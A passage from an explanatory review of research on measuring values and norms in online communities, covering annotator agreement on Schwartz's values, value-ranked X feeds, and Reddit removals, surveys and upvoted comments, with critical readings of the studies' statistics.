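Even if r/vegan's members really do dislike conformity, as the profile suggests, a moderator would learn little from this about the forum's own standards. People who reject society's rules about food can be very strict about their own, and may object when a newcomer posts a recipe with honey in it. Borenstein and colleagues kept only content with at least ten upvotes, so their data can't be used to check whether this is true of r/vegan. To learn what a forum approves of, one also needs to know what its members ignore or vote down.

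### How far do readers agree?

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement between readers on a much larger scale. They took posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and used GPT-4o to filter out incomprehensible ones and to find more posts that might express the rarer values. After completing a short training and passing a test, 1,079 people each rated 30 posts for all nineteen values. This gave ratings for 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

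The researchers compared ratings by rank correlation, which looks only at the order in which a reader places the nineteen values for a post.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| One person and another person | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |

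The fine-tuned version was GPT-4o trained on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed unusually well. Its ratings of new posts matched an individual's ratings about as well as the average rating of eight or more other people did.

A model can match people better than they match each other because any one reader has quirks, and averaging removes many of them. If Ana finds humility everywhere and Ben never finds it, a prediction in the middle will be closer to each of them than they are to each other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar result when they tested their own prompted model on 4,503 of these posts. Its root-mean-square error in predicting the consensus was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for individual raters. On moral foundations, *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that leading language models perform about as well as the top human annotators. So a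 platform that wants to know how an average reader would interpret a post can reasonably use a model, though these results don't show whether the average reader is the right one to ask about.

The correlations are very low, partly because rank correlation penalises disagreement heavily when most ratings are zero. Suppose two readers both give a post 4 for caring, and one also gives it 1 for dependability. They differ by one point on one of the nineteen values, but their correlation drops from 1 to 0.73. If each reader finds a single, different value, the correlation is about −0.05, whether the two values are neighbours on the circle, such as caring and dependability, or opposites, such as caring and power. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise against treating 0.201 as an absolute level of agreement, and use the figures only to compare different kinds of rater.

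They also report that individual ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.11 points overall on a scale from 0 to 6, and that this difference varied a lot between values.

| Most disputed | Average distance | Least disputed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | Personal security | 0.41 |
| Humility | 1.62 | Power over people | 0.65 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | Power through resources | 0.69 |

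The distances may be low partly because the values rarely appear. If hardly anyone finds personal security in any post, nearly all the ratings will be zero and will match, but those matches are little evidence of whether people would agree on the posts that do express it.

### Error or different perceptions?

People might disagree because they rate carelessly or inconsistently, or because they really do perceive different values in the same post.

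The rating procedure left room for error. The task took about an hour, and raters worked down a tree, starting with broad groups such as self-transcendence and opening only the groups they thought were present. A rater who was unsure about self-transcendence and marked it absent would give zero to every value beneath it, so one uncertain choice could produce several disagreements. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models in the annotation*, found that a text's complexity and polarity also affect how much its labels vary, for both people and well-calibrated models.

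But random error doesn't explain all the disagreement between annotators. For 8 of the 19 values, how much people cared about a value predicted whether they would find it in a post. These were the two kinds of power, achievement, the two kinds of self-direction, stimulation, and personal and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. People's rating habits also carry over to new posts. Adjusting the fine-tuned model to each person with a few calibration questions raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports similar evidence for moral foundations. Modelling each annotator separately should help more where annotators disagree more, but only if the extra disagreement isn't random. It improved F1 by 19.9% for authority, where annotators agree less, and by 6.8% for fairness, where they agree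 more.

Projection doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, though. The eight values include the three least disputed but none of the three most disputed, which are caring, humility and dependability. How much people value those three doesn't obviously explain why they disagree about them.

The labels may explain some of the disagreement about caring and dependability. Schwartz restricts both to people one is close to, and Touché warns its annotators that caring will seldom appear except where a text describes individual experiences. Everyday English has no such restriction. A reader who uses the ordinary meaning of caring will rate an appeal for earthquake victims high on it, while one who remembers Schwartz's definition will rate it zero, even though both understand the appeal in the same way. Clearer instructions could reduce this kind of disagreement, though the training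 that Epstein and colleagues provided evidently didn't remove it.

Other cases look like honest differences of interpretation. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator connected it with universalism, since more parties give more people a chance, and another with achievement and personal security, since such a system might solve problems better. The researchers trained a model to predict from an argument's text alone whether four annotators would disagree about a value. It reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then checking whether the predictions differed worked worse than random guessing. So it was easier to predict which arguments would divide people than to predict how each person would label them.

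A more direct test would be to have the same people rate the same posts again a few weeks later. If their new ratings matched their old ones no better than they matched other people's, the disagreement would be mostly error, and a platform could fix it by averaging more raters. If people were consistent with themselves, averaging could make things worse. For example, if half the readers gave a post 6 for humility and the other half gave it 0, the average of 3 would not reflect how any of them read it.

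## What happens when a feed is ranked by Schwartz's values?

A model will misjudge the values in some posts, but a feed contains enough posts that the ranking can still give users roughly what they asked for. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that reorders a person's feed on X, formerly Twitter, by Schwartz's nineteen values, then tested whether people could recognise the result.

### From scores to a feed

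The system first has GPT-4o score each post from 0 to 6 on every value, using the text, any images, and the titles and descriptions of links. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). To rank a post, the system multiplies each of its value scores by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results:

*post score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉*

Here *v* is the model's score for a value and *w* is the user's weight. Posts with the highest totals go to the top, and tied posts stay in X's original order.

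Here is an invented example with three posts and two users, Maria and Leo. All the values not listed have a weight of 0.

| | Tradition | Stimulation | Caring | Achievement | Maria's total | Leo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four generations of us have baked this Easter bread" | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | −2.25 |
| "First solo skydive, and I beat my coach's record" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −2.5 | 1 |
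| "Quit my job to look after Mum. Never done anything like it" | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *Maria's weights* | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| *Leo's weights* | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | | |

Maria sees the bread first and the skydive last. Leo sees the post about Mum first, even though his largest positive weight is on stimulation, because the skydiver is also boasting and Leo has asked for less of that. If he changed his achievement weight from −1 to −0.5, the skydive would score 3 and move to the top.

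Adding up the scores favours posts that touch on many values at once. If a user gives five values a weight of 1, a post that scores 2 on all five gets 10 points, while a post that scores 6 on just one of them gets 6. The scores also don't show when a post opposes a value. GPT-4o is supposed to give 0 for tradition both to a post that has nothing to do with it and to a post that mocks it, so Maria can't use her tradition slider to avoid the mockery.

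On the posts that Epstein and colleagues collected, GPT-4o's scores differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for an individual annotator. However, the model did slightly worse than an individual annotator on stimulation, achievement and personal security. Of these, stimulation matters most because it is one of the most common values on X.

### Recognising one value

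In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their feeds. In each of four trials, the system ranked about 270 posts from the participant's feed by one of that person's top values, with a weight of 1 for that value and 0 for the rest. The participant saw the top 20 posts beside the top 20 in X's own order, without labels, and chose the feed with more content reflecting the value.

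Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, where guessing would give 50%. The results varied a lot between values:

| Value | Trials | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | 4 | 100% | 100–100% |
| Conformity to rules | 16 | 93.8% | 81–100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79–97% |
| Concern for all people | 55 | 89.1% | 82–96% |
| Self-direction in thought | 84 | 72.6% | 63–81% |
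| Power through resources | 8 | 62.5% | 25–100% |
| Self-direction in action | 71 | 62.0% | 51–73% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% | 24–71% |

Many of these samples are tiny. The interval for power over people looks perfectly precise only because the researchers calculated it by resampling four identical results. Chance alone would produce four correct results one time in 16. The contrast between concern for all people and self-direction in action has much better support. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's feed already favours values such as self-direction, so ranking by them changes less, and that people may find some of the definitions harder to understand.

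A success rate of 76.1% is well above chance, but the task was in one respect quite easy. If a tenth of the 270 posts expressed caring, all 20 posts in the value-ranked feed could express it, compared with about two in a typical 20 from the same pool. People should rarely miss a difference that large, unless they and GPT-4o disagree about which posts are caring. The task could be harder for rare values, because the system would use a value even if only one post expressed it. All the other posts would then tie at 0 and stay in X's order, so the participant would be comparing X's feed with an almost identical copy that had one post moved to the top.

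### Several values at once

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people chose their own weights. Everyone saw nineteen sliders, but some groups could change only one, two, three, four or five of them, while another group could change them all. Participants could watch their feed reorder as they moved the sliders. They then did four side-by-side comparisons with new posts, and this time had to say which feed used their weights.

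People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more than one were right 61.5% of the time. If a person in each trial either recognised the feed or tossed a coin, these rates would mean that people recognised the feed in 45% of trials after changing one slider and 23% after changing more than one, compared with 52% in the first experiment.

The drop from one slider to several was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers tested for it only after noticing it in the results. In their main analysis, they tested for a steady decline as people changed more sliders and did not find a significant one (p = 0.14). Still, a pilot with 150 people had already shown a sharp drop after one slider and then a plateau, so the pattern is probably real.

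A system could follow the user's weights exactly and still do badly on this test, because it takes users some effort to work out what a mix of six preferences should look like. The test therefore measures how well people understand their settings as well as how well the ranking works. A user may want a little less boasting and slightly more tradition but be unable to spot the difference in 20 posts.

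### What people asked for

Among the 47 people who could change every slider, the weights they set correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.39 on average, and the correlation was positive for 93.6% of them. So people tend to ask for content that reflects their own values, but the relationship is loose. It may also be somewhat inflated, because participants filled in the questionnaire just before they set the sliders.

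A separate study, in which 13 people thought aloud while using the sliders, helps explain why the link isn't stronger. One participant cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down because discussions of it on X tend to bring out the worst in people. Another turned up achievement to get more posts about AI. He got them, along with posts from a motivational speaker he liked but hadn't thought to ask for. He compared the sliders to factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements with a few underlying factors.

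This is the best case for a fixed list. It gives people a short vocabulary for saying what they want more of and what they would give up for it, and it applies to topics they haven't thought of. But *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) warns that preset sliders reflect their designers' judgements about what a good feed looks like, and may nudge users towards those values instead of the ones they would have named themselves.

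The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with 50% for a random shuffle. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because X had already selected these posts from a much larger pool, and the correlation covers only their order within that selection. The two rankings may also differ because X's order reflects other things users want, such as news from friends.

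However, the researchers suggest that X's order may already reflect a little of what users value. When they repeated the experiment with a random shuffle in place of X's order, people who could change all the sliders recognised their feed 69.4% of the time, up from 61.0%. Only 37 people took part in that condition, so the evidence is weak at best.

Personal values also scored higher than social ones in X's feeds. The researchers added up each value's scores across a feed, counting posts near the top more heavily, so a value could score at most about 42 in a feed of 20 posts. Values focused on the self averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values focused on others or society. Hedonism was highest at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. This fits the claim that engagement ranking favours enjoyment and novelty, but the researchers had no sample of everything posted on X to compare it with,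 so the scores may simply reflect how much people post about having fun.

When users set the weights, self-transcendence values such as caring and tolerance rose by 4.47 on average, while self-enhancement values such as achievement rose by 1.27. No group fell, because the formula moves posts with more value content up the feed.

### A larger library

Schwartz's nineteen values may be too few. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) offered users of X a library of 78 values from six existing lists. Three of the lists are general: Rokeach's values, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The others cover recommender systems, Reddit, and the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers removed values that a single post can't express, such as control over one's recommender, and merged values that usually appeared in the same posts.

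Alexandria uses the same weighted sum, but GPT-4o-mini scores each value on a simpler scale of 0, 1 or 2. Alexandria reorders about 70 posts at a time on the live site, which takes five to ten seconds.

In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to the single list they had tried first. The researchers also ran an experiment with 257 people, in which 44 got the full library and the rest got one of the six lists. People given a single list named a value missing from it in 84 responses, and the library had a counterpart for 55 of these. This is decent evidence that some of the lists were too narrow (Maslow's offered six choices). But Schwartz's list wasn't one of the six, so the experiment can't show whether the library's 78 values work better than his 19.

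The weight people gave a value also depended on which other values they could choose. Equality had an average weight of 0.50 among people who saw only the list it came from, but 0.07 among those with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced it with more specific values such as tolerance. If so, a slider setting is a poor measure of how much someone cares about a value. In another example, 41% of people with the full library asked for less of "a world at peace" and 39% asked for more. Presumably few of those who asked for less opposed peace itself. Posts about peace are often about war, which many people don't want to read about.

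Jahanbakhsh and colleagues correctly criticise Alexandria for not modelling which values conflict. Schwartz's value circle does model this, but their own ranking formula doesn't use the circle. Both systems let a user turn up two opposing values without any warning, then add up the scores in the same way. The circle could help a designer build such a warning.

Opposing values also conflict less in a feed than in a single action, because a feed can show a post about a church service followed by one about a skydive. Posts compete for space near the top, and they compete just as much when their values are compatible.

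There is only weak evidence that users follow the circle when they set their weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report a correlation of −0.15 between the distance separating two values on the circle and the product of their weights, which they interpret as users favouring compatible values together. However, the paper's distance formula gives 1 for identical positions and −1 for opposite ones, so a negative correlation would mean the reverse. The formula may be a misprint, but the effect is small either way.

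### Would a value-ranked feed be better?

People can recognise a feed without wanting to keep it. The two recognition experiments didn't measure whether people preferred their new feed, and each lasted a single session. Someone who asks for more humility and less pleasure might be proud of the resulting feed at first but bored by it a few days later.

Settings can also lose their effect over time. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a tool that keeps asking people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts and adjusts the feed to match. A ten-day study compared it with a version that left users to update their preferences themselves. Users who were prompted refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who were not. By the researchers' measure, 49.3% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared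 with 20.3% in the other group's. Only 15 people took part, and they described their preferences in their own words instead of choosing from a list of values, but the result suggests that sliders set only once might soon lose much of their effect.

The effects on society are unknown too. Feed order can affect political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X, in which changing how much hostile partisan content people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. Value sliders could improve or worsen those feelings. Kolluri and colleagues worry that people will amplify only the values that suit their politics, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can turn a value up or down.

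In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of trial needed to measure how ranking a feed by values affects its users. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted content such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a small amount, and had no detectable effect on well-being. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A recognition test would not reveal the change in hostility or in users' experiences.

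Neither value-ranking system has been tested against the norms of a particular community. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a subreddit could build a feed around its own priorities, but their participants all used X, where posts from many communities appear side by side. Their library includes "adherence to norms", defined as following and respecting community rules and standards. A model given only this definition and a post can detect talk about rules, but it can't reliably determine whether the post breaks its forum's rules, because the prompt doesn't include them.

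## What do particular online communities value?

About half of all subreddits have no written rules, according to *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), so researchers often can't use written rules to learn a forum's norms. They have instead looked at which comments moderators remove, what people say they want from their communities, and which comments members upvote. These methods don't always give the same results.

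### What moderators remove

Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a separate model to distinguish its removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran all the removed comments through all 100 models to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed them. After grouping the subreddits whose models tended to make similar predictions, they sorted each group's removed comments into topics. Three people read examples from each topic and named the norm that the comments broke.

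This produced 8 "macro" norms, 21 "meso" norms and 15 "micro" norms.

| Scale | Who enforces the norm | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Nearly every subreddit (at least 96 of the 100 models agreed) | Racist and homophobic abuse, personal attacks, links to pornography, criticism of moderators |
| Meso | A group of subreddits | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
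| Micro | One subreddit | High-school science theories (r/askscience), arguing with the person who posted (r/creepyPMs) |

Most of the macro norms are unsurprising, but some of the meso norms look odd to outsiders. For example, moderators in some communities remove comments that thank someone. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest they do this because a thank-you, though polite, is one more comment for thousands of readers to scroll past.

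The method has some weaknesses. The models' average F1 was only 0.71, even though half of the test comments were removed ones. The annotators who named the norms couldn't see the conversations around the comments, and they couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. Some of the norms they did name are doubtful. One, which forbids talking about romantic relationships and sex, supposedly applies in a group of 43 subreddits that includes r/relationships and r/sex. The annotators had probably found a subject that many removed comments shared, not the reason moderators removed them.

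Removals also reveal little about what a community likes. They record the decisions of moderators, who may have interests of their own. For example, members of a subreddit might not agree that criticising its moderators should be against the rules.

### What members and moderators say they want

Another approach is to ask people what they value. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2024), in *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, sorted 1,481 survey responses from Reddit users into 29 kinds of value under nine headings. They had already used the headings from an early version, circulated in 2021, with slight changes in a much larger survey, *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?* (2022). In that survey, 2,769 people answered questions about up to three subreddits each, covering 2,151 subreddits in all, and ranked nine values by their importance in each one.

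On average, communities valued quality of content most. They placed the least value on community size and on democracy, meaning members' input into moderators' decisions. But ratings differed greatly between kinds of community. News communities rated trust 2.62 points higher than meme communities did, on an eight-point scale. Communities built around an identity, such as r/teenagers, rated inclusion 1.21 points higher than communities for sharing pictures and videos did.

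Communities disagreed most about safety, which the survey defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. Weld and colleagues report that it was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the communities were probably represented by only one or two people. Only 404 communities had three or more responses, and safety is unlikely to have ranked first or last in 347 of them.

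There is better evidence that members of the same community disagree about how safe it is. Members disagreed 47% more about their community's current safety than about the current state of the other values. Weld and colleagues think the people who find a community unsafe are probably those who have had bad experiences there. If they are a minority, the community's average will barely reflect their views.

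On average, both moderators and other members in the survey wanted their communities to be more democratic, but moderators wanted a smaller increase. The survey asked whether each community should have less democracy, more, or about the same. On the resulting scale, where zero means no change, moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. This gap is behind the survey's best-known finding, that moderators want their communities to be "56.7% less democratic" than other members do. Members also ranked democracy around sixth of the nine values, while moderators ranked it around seventh, and about twice as many moderators as other members wanted less of it.

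Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan surveyed moderators in 2024 about the behaviour they wanted to encourage. They sorted the answers into 21 attributes, including supporting newcomers and asking questions. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Internet’s Hidden Values* that the most common attribute was being prosocial, which covers behaviour such as politeness and compassion. Many of the moderators were already rewarding behaviour they liked. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool that helps moderators do this from the queue where they review comments for removal.

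### What members upvote

To find out what communities reward in practice, Goyal and colleagues collected 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 of the 100 subreddits that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had studied. They took 100 comments per subreddit for 2016 (May 2016 to February 2017, almost the same period as the removals) and 100 for 2022, all scoring above the 95th percentile for their subreddit that year. They treat upvotes as a stand-in for what a community finds desirable, although, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), some moderators don't consider upvotes a sign of quality.

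The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of the subreddit, a comment, and the comment it replied to. They told the model that the reply had received many upvotes and asked for one to three keywords that might explain why. The model could also answer "N/A" if the reply seemed to deserve downvotes instead. The answers contained 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022. Many were near-synonyms, so the researchers grouped them with software and then corrected the groups by hand.

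| How many of the 80 subreddits | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60 (macro) | 3 values: humour, relatability, conciseness | 2 values: humour, relatability |
| Between 20 and 60 (meso) | 13 values, such as nostalgia, creativity and respect | 20 values, such as accuracy, authenticity and respect |
| At most 20 (micro) | 47 values, such as gameplay and traditionalism | 49 values, such as resilience and dissent |

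The paper's totals, 64 and 72, are each one higher than the sums here because they include "N/A" as a value. Goyal and colleagues also use "micro" more loosely than Chandrasekharan and colleagues, who call a norm micro when it belongs to a single subreddit.

Humour appeared in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. In both years combined, GPT-4o assigned humour to 42% of the comments and relatability to 48%.

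This is hard to reconcile with the removals. In 2016, moderators in a group of 22 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, were apparently deleting jokes, yet jokes were among the most upvoted comments in those two subreddits in the same period. Perhaps moderators delete only the bad jokes, or perhaps members enjoy what moderators are trying to discourage. Or the two subreddits may hardly reward jokes at all. Goyal and colleagues don't say how many comments must express a value for it to count as present in a subreddit, so a single joke among a hundred comments may have been enough.

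The rarer values sometimes match a forum's rules. For example, r/depression restricts advice, and GPT-4o did not find "guidance" among the values there. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that rules influence what gets upvoted. This is weak evidence, because guidance was missing from at least 60 of the 80 subreddits. Their better example is r/legaladvice and r/science, which both discourage personal anecdotes. "Personal" was missing from both, although it was fairly common elsewhere in 2022.

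Some of what people value in a community can't be seen in a single comment. Goyal and colleagues' values cover only 11 of the 29 kinds of value that Weld and colleagues found by asking people. The rest include the size of the community and how its moderators behave. Goyal and colleagues' values cover more of the survey of moderators, 14 of 21 attributes, but they leave out supporting newcomers because the model is given only a comment and its parent, which don't show whether anyone is new.

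### Do communities reward kindness?

Moderators most often say they want prosocial behaviour, so kind and polite comments might do well. Goyal and colleagues tested this with existing models that score a comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness. They combined the three scores into one and checked, for each subreddit, whether it predicted if a comment was in the high or low group. They sampled up to 5,000 comments per subreddit and year, half from each group.

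The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5 means that raising the prosociality score by one unit multiplies the odds of a high score by five. Even odds would become 5 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 83%. The paper describes such comments as "five times more likely" to do well, which is not the same as having five times the odds. An odds ratio below 1 means that more prosocial comments are less likely to do well.

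The odds ratio was above 5 only in r/aww, r/pokemongo and r/science in 2016, and in r/photoshopbattles in 2022. It was below 1 in 76.3% of subreddits in 2016 and 82% in 2022. But these percentages leave out every subreddit without a statistically significant result. The paper gives the number of subreddits above 1, so it is possible to work out the rest:

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio above 1 | 14 | 9 |
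| Odds ratio below 1 | 45 | 41 |
| No significant result | 21 | 30 |
| Below 1, as a share of significant results | 76.3% | 82% |
| Below 1, as a share of all 80 | 56% | 51% |

Prosocial comments did worse in slightly more than half of the subreddits, not in the "vast majority" that the paper claims. One likely explanation is that the models give high scores to comments such as "thank you so much for sharing this", which few people bother to upvote and some moderators delete. Communities may appreciate kindness and still see no reason to upvote a polite but empty comment.

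Goyal and colleagues also asked how many of their extracted values the prosociality models could pick up. They counted a comment as highly prosocial if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average. Then, for each value, they calculated what share of the comments expressing it were highly prosocial, and counted the value as captured if the share was at least 25%. This was true of 14 values in 2016 and 10 in 2022:

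- 2016: 64 − 14 = 50 values missed, and 50 ÷ 64 = 78.1%.
- 2022: 72 − 10 = 62 values missed, and 62 ÷ 72 = 86.1%.
- The average of the two is 82.1%.

Leaving out "N/A" makes almost no difference (81.8%). This is the source of the abstract's claim that prosociality measures failed to capture 82% of values on average.

The figure counts every value equally, so humour, which GPT-4o found in thousands of comments, matters no more than a value it found in a handful. The 25% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of all comments will be highly prosocial, and so should about 16% of the comments expressing a value unrelated to kindness. Politeness models also weren't designed to detect values such as futurism or conciseness. Still, the result shows that a platform can't find what its communities reward by looking for kindness alone. More worryingly, the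 models rated as highly prosocial only 46% of the comments that GPT-4o had labelled with prosociality itself.

### Are the extracted values right?

Two annotators checked GPT-4o's keywords for 160 of the 2022 comments and found that 77% of the values were present. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.73 without "relatable", the value they disagreed about most, but this exclusion matters because "relatable" was also the most common value in the study.

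The check is useful, but it only tested whether a comment showed the value, and a funny comment can get its upvotes for being right. The bigger problem is that GPT-4o never extracted values from low-scoring comments, so there is nothing to compare the popular ones with. If 42% of both popular and low-scoring comments are jokes, then people there joke a lot, but the community isn't rewarding humour. The prompt made this worse by stating that people had upvoted the comment, which encourages GPT-4o to find a reason. Its instruction to reuse keywords from earlier comments where possible keeps the vocabulary consistent but may favour vague words that fit almost anything, such as "relatable".

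The model could still refuse, and it answered "N/A" for 135 of the 16,000 comments. The researchers sorted its explanations into six groups:

| GPT-4o's reason for refusing | Comments |
|---|---|
| Offensive or derogatory language | 58 |
| Personal attack or harassment | 25 |
| Off-topic or irrelevant | 18 |
| Low effort or no value | 15 |
| Insensitive about a sensitive topic | 10 |
| Controversial or divisive | 9 |

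In all of these cases, the community had put the comment in its top 5% and the model labeled it as deserving downvotes. Goyal and colleagues suggest that safety training makes GPT-4o less likely to say anything good about such comments. This makes it poorly suited to studying communities that enjoy insults, because it will leave out what makes them different. The refusals fell from 122 in 2016 to 13 in 2022. The researchers don't explain the drop, but stricter moderation may have caused it, since they excluded comments that moderators had removed.

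A second model, Gemma-3-27B, found almost the same values. But GPT-4o found that conciseness was nearly universal in 2016 and not in 2022, while Gemma found it nearly universal in both years. The apparent decline may therefore reflect GPT-4o more than a change on Reddit.

### Do a community's values change?

To look at change more closely, Goyal and colleagues compared the subreddit r/2007scape, where about 1.2 million members discuss the online game Old School RuneScape, with r/TwoXChromosomes, where about 14 million discuss women's perspectives.

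| | r/2007scape | r/TwoXChromosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Values in 2016 | 9 | 12 |
| Gone by 2022 | Agreement, insight | None |
| New in 2022 | Expertise, respect, passion, critical perspective | Authenticity |
| Values in 2022 | 11 | 13 |

Goyal and colleagues infer that the values found in both years are the core ones, such as nostalgia and helpfulness for the RuneScape players and empathy and safety for r/TwoXChromosomes. They also think the players came to prefer critical perspectives to agreement. This is plausible, but each list is based on just 100 comments. If 1% of a subreddit's popular comments showed expertise in both years, a sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. Several values could therefore appear in only one year's list by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples can't measure how common each value was.

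New members bring habits from elsewhere, which should change a community somewhat. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* by treating a user's comments in a subreddit as a mixture of that subreddit's language and the language of the places where the user had been active a month earlier. The mixture predicted new comments slightly better than a model in which everyone fully adopts the local language, and much better than one in which nobody does. So newcomers seem to adapt to a community more than they change it. Among nine subreddits examined more closely, people conformed more where the topic was narrow and the moderation strict. Copying a forum's vocabulary isn't the same as sharing its values, but the finding suggests that a small, strict forum should keep its character for longer.

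### Can Schwartz's values describe what communities reward?

The table below compares seven of Goyal and colleagues' values with Schwartz's, which they didn't do themselves. The matches are informal, based on Schwartz's definitions, and no experiment has tested them.

| Value found on Reddit | Closest of Schwartz's nineteen | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | Tradition | Good |
| Creativity | Self-direction in thought | Good |
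| Respect | Interpersonal conformity | Fair |
| Social commentary | Concern for all people | Fair, if the writer is asking for justice |
| Humour | Hedonism | Poor |
| Relatability | None | |
| Conciseness | None | |

Conciseness doesn't qualify as a value because it isn't a goal that guides people across many situations. Someone who upvotes one-line replies on Reddit may love thousand-page novels. Preferring short comments on a busy thread is closer to a norm, or to an idea of good writing. Humour is linked to pleasure, but as with the "Kevin" in-joke, a hedonism score can't distinguish the jokes a community loves from the ones it ignores.

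The three values that fit Schwartz's taxonomy worst were the most widespread in 2016, while traditionalism, which fits best, appeared in at most 20 subreddits. A profile based on Schwartz's taxonomy would therefore miss much of what GPT-4o found in popular comments.

Schwartz's list does better in one respect, though, because it includes unattractive values such as power over people. Asking a model what is good about a comment works badly when people liked the comment for being cruel. GPT-4o refused to name a value for 25 comments that it classed as personal attacks, but a rater using Schwartz's list could say that some of them express a wish to dominate.

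Even when a Schwartz value fits a community, it can be too broad to distinguish it from communities with different norms. Among the subreddits that Borenstein and colleagues found most favourable to benevolence are r/Petloss, for people grieving for a pet, and r/freebsd, for users of an operating system. This makes sense, since people in both help each other. But a good reply in r/freebsd might be a single command that fixes the problem, and a reply that brisk would be dreadful in r/Petloss.

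*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale, in national customs. The study took norms from descriptions of 75 countries and had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assign each one up to three of Schwartz's nineteen values, or none. The model assigned at least one value to 3,495 of the 9,261 records, leaving about 62% with none. For example, it linked the Thai norm of generally not criticising others directly to interpersonal conformity, but found no matching value for the Indonesian norm of not opening a gift as soon as it is received.

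The 62% depends heavily on the labelling rules and on the model. A more generous labeller could also assign interpersonal conformity to waiting to open a gift, because waiting spares the giver embarrassment. Human raters thought the values the model assigned fitted well (4.53 out of 5 on average), but those ratings can't show how many values it missed.

Linking a norm to a value also leaves a lot undecided. To spare the giver's feelings, people in one country might put a gift aside, while people in another might open it at once and look delighted. Arif and colleagues asked three language models for advice in these situations. Between 61% and 75% of the answers matched the local custom when the models were given only the relevant value, compared with 76% to 82% when they were given only the norm. The comparison is rough because the first test could include only records with a value. But adding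 the value to a prompt that already gave the country and the norm changed the results by less than three percentage points, and made them slightly worse for one of the three models.

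## How can a community's norms be learned, and from what evidence?

A person can learn a forum's norms by reading it for a few weeks and occasionally being told off, but a model has to learn them from records of what other people did. On Reddit, the useful records are votes, moderators' removals and written rules.

### Learning from votes

The simplest way to learn a community's norms from votes is to compare popular comments with unpopular ones, but these differ in many ways. If formal comments do well on r/askscience, where the public asks scientists questions, it may be only because the people who write formally know more science.

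Park and colleagues avoid this problem with VALUESCOPE, a system that rewrites real comments to change one feature, such as formality, while keeping the content the same. One model scores how formal each version is, and another predicts how many votes each would get in a given subreddit.

In one example, the comment "ty!" has a formality score of 0.2 and a predicted vote score of 2. Rewritten as "thank you", it has a formality score of 0.4 and a predicted vote score of 5. Both versions express the same thanks, under the same post and at the same time, so the method attributes the three-point increase in the predicted vote score to the added formality.

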